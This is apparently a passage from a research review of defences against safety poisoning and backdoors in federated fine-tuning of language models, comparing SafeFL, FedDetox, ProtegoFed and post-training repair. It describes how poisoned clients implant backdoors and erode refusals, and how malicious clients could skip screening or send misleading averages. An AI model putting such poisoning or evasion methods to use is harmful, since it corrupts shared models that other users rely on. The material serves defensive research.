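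The evidence on heterogeneity is encouraging but limited. When each client held only three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the clustering version classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly, compared with 67% to 81% for FLAME. In another trial, Dou and colleagues varied the unevenness of the split from 0.1 to 0.9. With ten classes, 0.1 is an even mix by their own definition, although they described it as extreme. The clustering version did no worse at 0.9 than at 0.1.

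SafeFL also depends on an outlier test. In the early rounds, the server clusters the clients and averages only the largest cluster, to keep attackers out of the saved models. If six honest clients worked on medicine and five on maths, the synthetic data might reflect medicine alone, and the maths clients could then have high losses for the rest of training.

None of the trials included a language model, and the method would need changes to work on one. The server improves its examples by small adjustments, which suits pixels but not words. Making the examples with the CIFAR-10 settings takes 75,000 training steps, whereas all the clients in Ye and colleagues' main federation took 3,000 in total. A client that poisons only answers to harmful requests might also have a normal loss on examples that imitate ordinary chats.

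### Filtering harmful examples on the client

A client can read its own data, so it can look for bad examples directly. Zhu and colleagues designed FedDetox for clients who do not know that their data, such as old chat logs, contain harmful material. Before federated training starts, the server trains a classifier with 25 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone, to imitate Llama Guard 3-8B, a large safety classifier. The server uses about 14,000 examples, 40% of them malicious, and trains the small classifier to match both the large model's probabilities and the correct labels.

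Each client runs this filter on its requests before training. FedDetox uses direct preference optimisation, in which every request comes with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. When the filter flags a request, the client makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and the original harmful answer the rejected one. It then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

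where $x$ is the request, $\pi$ gives the current model's probability for an answer, $\pi_0$ gives the original model's, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A harmful example thus becomes a lesson in refusing.

In the federation with 40% harmful data, the filter lowered compliance on AdvBench from 30.8% to 14.0%, close to the original model's 10.8%. Deleting the flagged examples instead of replacing them with refusals gave 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from the added refusals. The model still answered 94.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 92.8% for the original, so the increase in refusals did not extend to safe prompts.

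Zhu and colleagues describe FedDetox's loss of general ability as minimal. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored within a point of a federation with only harmless data. The gap was larger on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. FedDetox scored 38.9%, compared with 45.8% with only harmless data and 33.9% with no filter.

The filter could also harm unusual honest clients, because it checks only the request, not the answer. A poison control centre might hold many questions about lethal doses, all with responsible answers. Under the procedure Zhu and colleagues describe, if a question were flagged, the centre's own answer would become the rejected one. The server would not exclude the centre, but the shared model would learn to refuse the questions the centre wanted it to answer. The trials mixed general instructions with clearly harmful material, so they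 are weak evidence about such clients.

### Filtering backdoors on the client

ProtegoFed looks for backdoor examples, which a safety filter could miss because the text may seem harmless. It addresses the case from the same group's earlier trial, where honest clients unknowingly trained on poisoned public data. Every client may hold some poisoned examples in this case, so excluding whole clients would also discard a lot of clean data.

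The screening takes place once, before the first round:

1. Each client computes the gradient of each training example with respect to one LoRA $B$ matrix in the last layer. It applies the discrete cosine transform, as FreqFed does to whole updates, and clusters the examples.
2. The client sends the server the average of its largest cluster. The server clusters these averages and returns the centre of the largest group.
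3. The client adds this centre to its own examples, clusters them again, and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the centre.

The exchange with the server helps clients whose data are mostly poisoned. If 70% of a client's examples carry a backdoor, its largest cluster is the poisoned one, and the client on its own would discard the clean examples. It can use the shared centre to identify which cluster to keep. Zhao and colleagues tested a federation in which 60% of the clients were in this position, split between two attackers with different triggers. The clients found 99% of the poisoned examples with the shared centre, compared with 11% without it.

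In the main trials, each of 25 clients held question-answering data, 10% of which was poisoned. The clients found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero for all four triggers on all four datasets. Krum and FreqFed mostly left the rate above 90% because they had no clean clients to select.

In one trial, screening with a $B$ matrix from the last layer found 100% of the poisoned examples, compared with only 28% for the first layer. This fits Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' finding that later layers separate backdoored adapters better. Screening with the $A$ matrix in the last layer found only 37%. A simpler explanation than the one Zhao and colleagues give, which is $A$'s random starting values, is that $B$ starts at zero, so the gradient with respect to $A$ is zero for every example.

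ProtegoFed also discards clean examples. In the hardest case in the main trials, the reported scores imply that about a quarter of the discarded examples were clean. When poison was spread very unevenly, about half were clean on one dataset. The effect on accuracy was small, and with no poison, screening lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset.

But in these trials, "uneven" refers to the amount of poison, and all the clients in a federation drew on the same dataset. If a client held 80 examples in English and 20 in Telugu, the Telugu examples might form their own cluster, far from a centre based mostly on English data, and the client would then discard them as poisoned.

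### Clients who ignore the screening

Both methods rely on the client to run the filter and use its output. A malicious client can skip the filter and train on any data, and the server cannot check because it never receives the data. Client-side screening therefore mainly helps honest clients. It may also make detection easier, since honest clients with cleaned data should differ less from one another in ways that look like an attack.

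Zhao and colleagues tested this division of labour with some clients that trained on unfiltered poisoned data and sent the server a misleading cluster average. Even when 40% of clients did this, the honest clients found more than 99% of their own poisoned examples. Adding FreqFed to exclude the malicious clients then removed the remaining backdoor, although FreqFed had failed when the honest clients did not clean their data first. The honest clients' data were evenly distributed in this trial, which is when FreqFed should work best.

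### Repairing the shared model

The server can also accept the poisoned updates and correct the model afterwards, without identifying the malicious clients. After the last round, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the shared LoRA matrices for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. Some examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and others paired normal requests with helpful answers to preserve the model's usefulness.

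They tried three sources for these examples. At level 1 the server takes them from existing datasets, at level 2 a separate language model writes them, and at level 3 the poisoned model writes them itself, with a reminder to be safe. The results below are for malicious clients with BeaverTails data. Helpfulness is the score out of ten on the first turn of MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability.

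| Model | MD-Judge, LMSYS-Chat | Helpfulness, LMSYS-Chat | MD-Judge, WildChat | Helpfulness, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.15 | 4.19 | 43.27 | 4.75 |
| Attack, no repair | 25.96 | 4.14 | 12.31 | 4.54 |
| Level 1 | 44.23 | 4.11 | 17.50 | 4.85 |
| Level 2 | 84.23 | 4.23 | 82.12 | 4.33 |
| Level 3 | 72.88 | 3.73 | 57.69 | 4.39 |

Level 2 made the model safer than it had been without an attack, partly because the honest clients' chats had taught it only moderate safety. The phrase check gives a less favourable result for LMSYS-Chat, with 77.31 after repair and 82.88 without an attack.

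Repair also made the outlier tests nearly redundant. When Ye and colleagues applied level 2 after each of the six tests, MD-Judge scores ranged from 82.31 to 88.08, compared with 84.23 when they applied it after plain averaging. Differences of this size could well be noise.

Li and colleagues repaired their models during federated training. In the trial where three malicious clients left after the first few rounds, three new clients joined for the final rounds and trained on harmless conversations written by an AI. By the end, the attack success rate had fallen below 10% on both lists of harmful requests.

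This reduced LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy by up to 3% on medical questions, which were the target task, and by 20% on maths, which none of the clients had trained on. The loss on the target task is milder than the phrase "significantly sacrifices" in their abstract suggests.

The two studies do not necessarily disagree about how much ability a model loses during repair. Ye and colleagues included normal requests in the repair data, while Li and colleagues used only conversations meant to teach harmlessness. The studies also used different measures, and a model could lose much of its ability in maths and still do well on the first turn of a general chat test. Ye and colleagues' repair data resembled what their honest clients had taught the model, whereas Li and colleagues' clients had trained on exam questions. Testing Ye and colleagues' mixed data on Li and colleagues' medical federation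 would show whether the normal requests protect specialist skills.

I expect repair to be a good last step before release, but it does not replace detection. In both studies, the malicious clients had stopped training before the repair. If they had continued, they could have undone it, and Li and colleagues' attack needed only about five rounds. Both studies also tested repair against safety poisoning. A backdoor might survive repair because the server cannot include an unknown trigger in the repair data.

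### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot run behaviour tests on single clients. This also rules out SafeFL, which needs each client's model to compute a loss.

Repair and FedDetox can still be used with secure aggregation, because repair needs only the combined model and FedDetox runs on the client. ProtegoFed is harder to reconcile with it because clients send their cluster averages separately. The server can reverse the cosine transform on each average to recover the client's mean gradient for one matrix over the examples in that cluster. This is much less than a full update, but it is the kind of information that secure aggregation is meant to hide.

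A compromise would be to aggregate securely within small groups and test each group's sum. Suppose 100 clients, one of them malicious, are randomly split into ten groups of ten in every round. An honest client has a 1 in 11 chance of sharing the attacker's group in any one round, and a chance below 0.1% of doing so in three rounds out of three. After three rounds, the server could then usually identify the attacker without seeing any individual update. This assumes that the test never errs, though, and averaging within a group cuts the malicious update to a tenth of its strength, which makes errors more likely. Smaller groups would strengthen the signal but give each client less privacy.

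Clients can also protect themselves by adding random noise to their updates, and the server can still examine each update. In Dou and colleagues' trials on CIFAR-10 with no attackers, the strongest noise they mention lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 85% to 70%.

### Simulations and deployed systems

All these results come from simulations in which the researchers assigned the roles and knew which clients or examples were bad. None of the five studies reports an attack on a deployed federated language model or an honest client that a real operator excluded by mistake. Their TPRs, FPRs and safety scores therefore depend on the honest data and attacks the researchers chose.

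A real operator would find it difficult to count false exclusions, because it cannot inspect an excluded client's data and the client may never learn why its contribution had no effect. Dou and colleagues reduce the harm from false exclusions by ignoring a flagged client only for the current round, since permanent removal could shut out honest clients. To measure the FPR, an operator would need some flagged clients to agree to an independent audit of their data. It would also need to audit some accepted clients to learn how many attackers the detector had missed.
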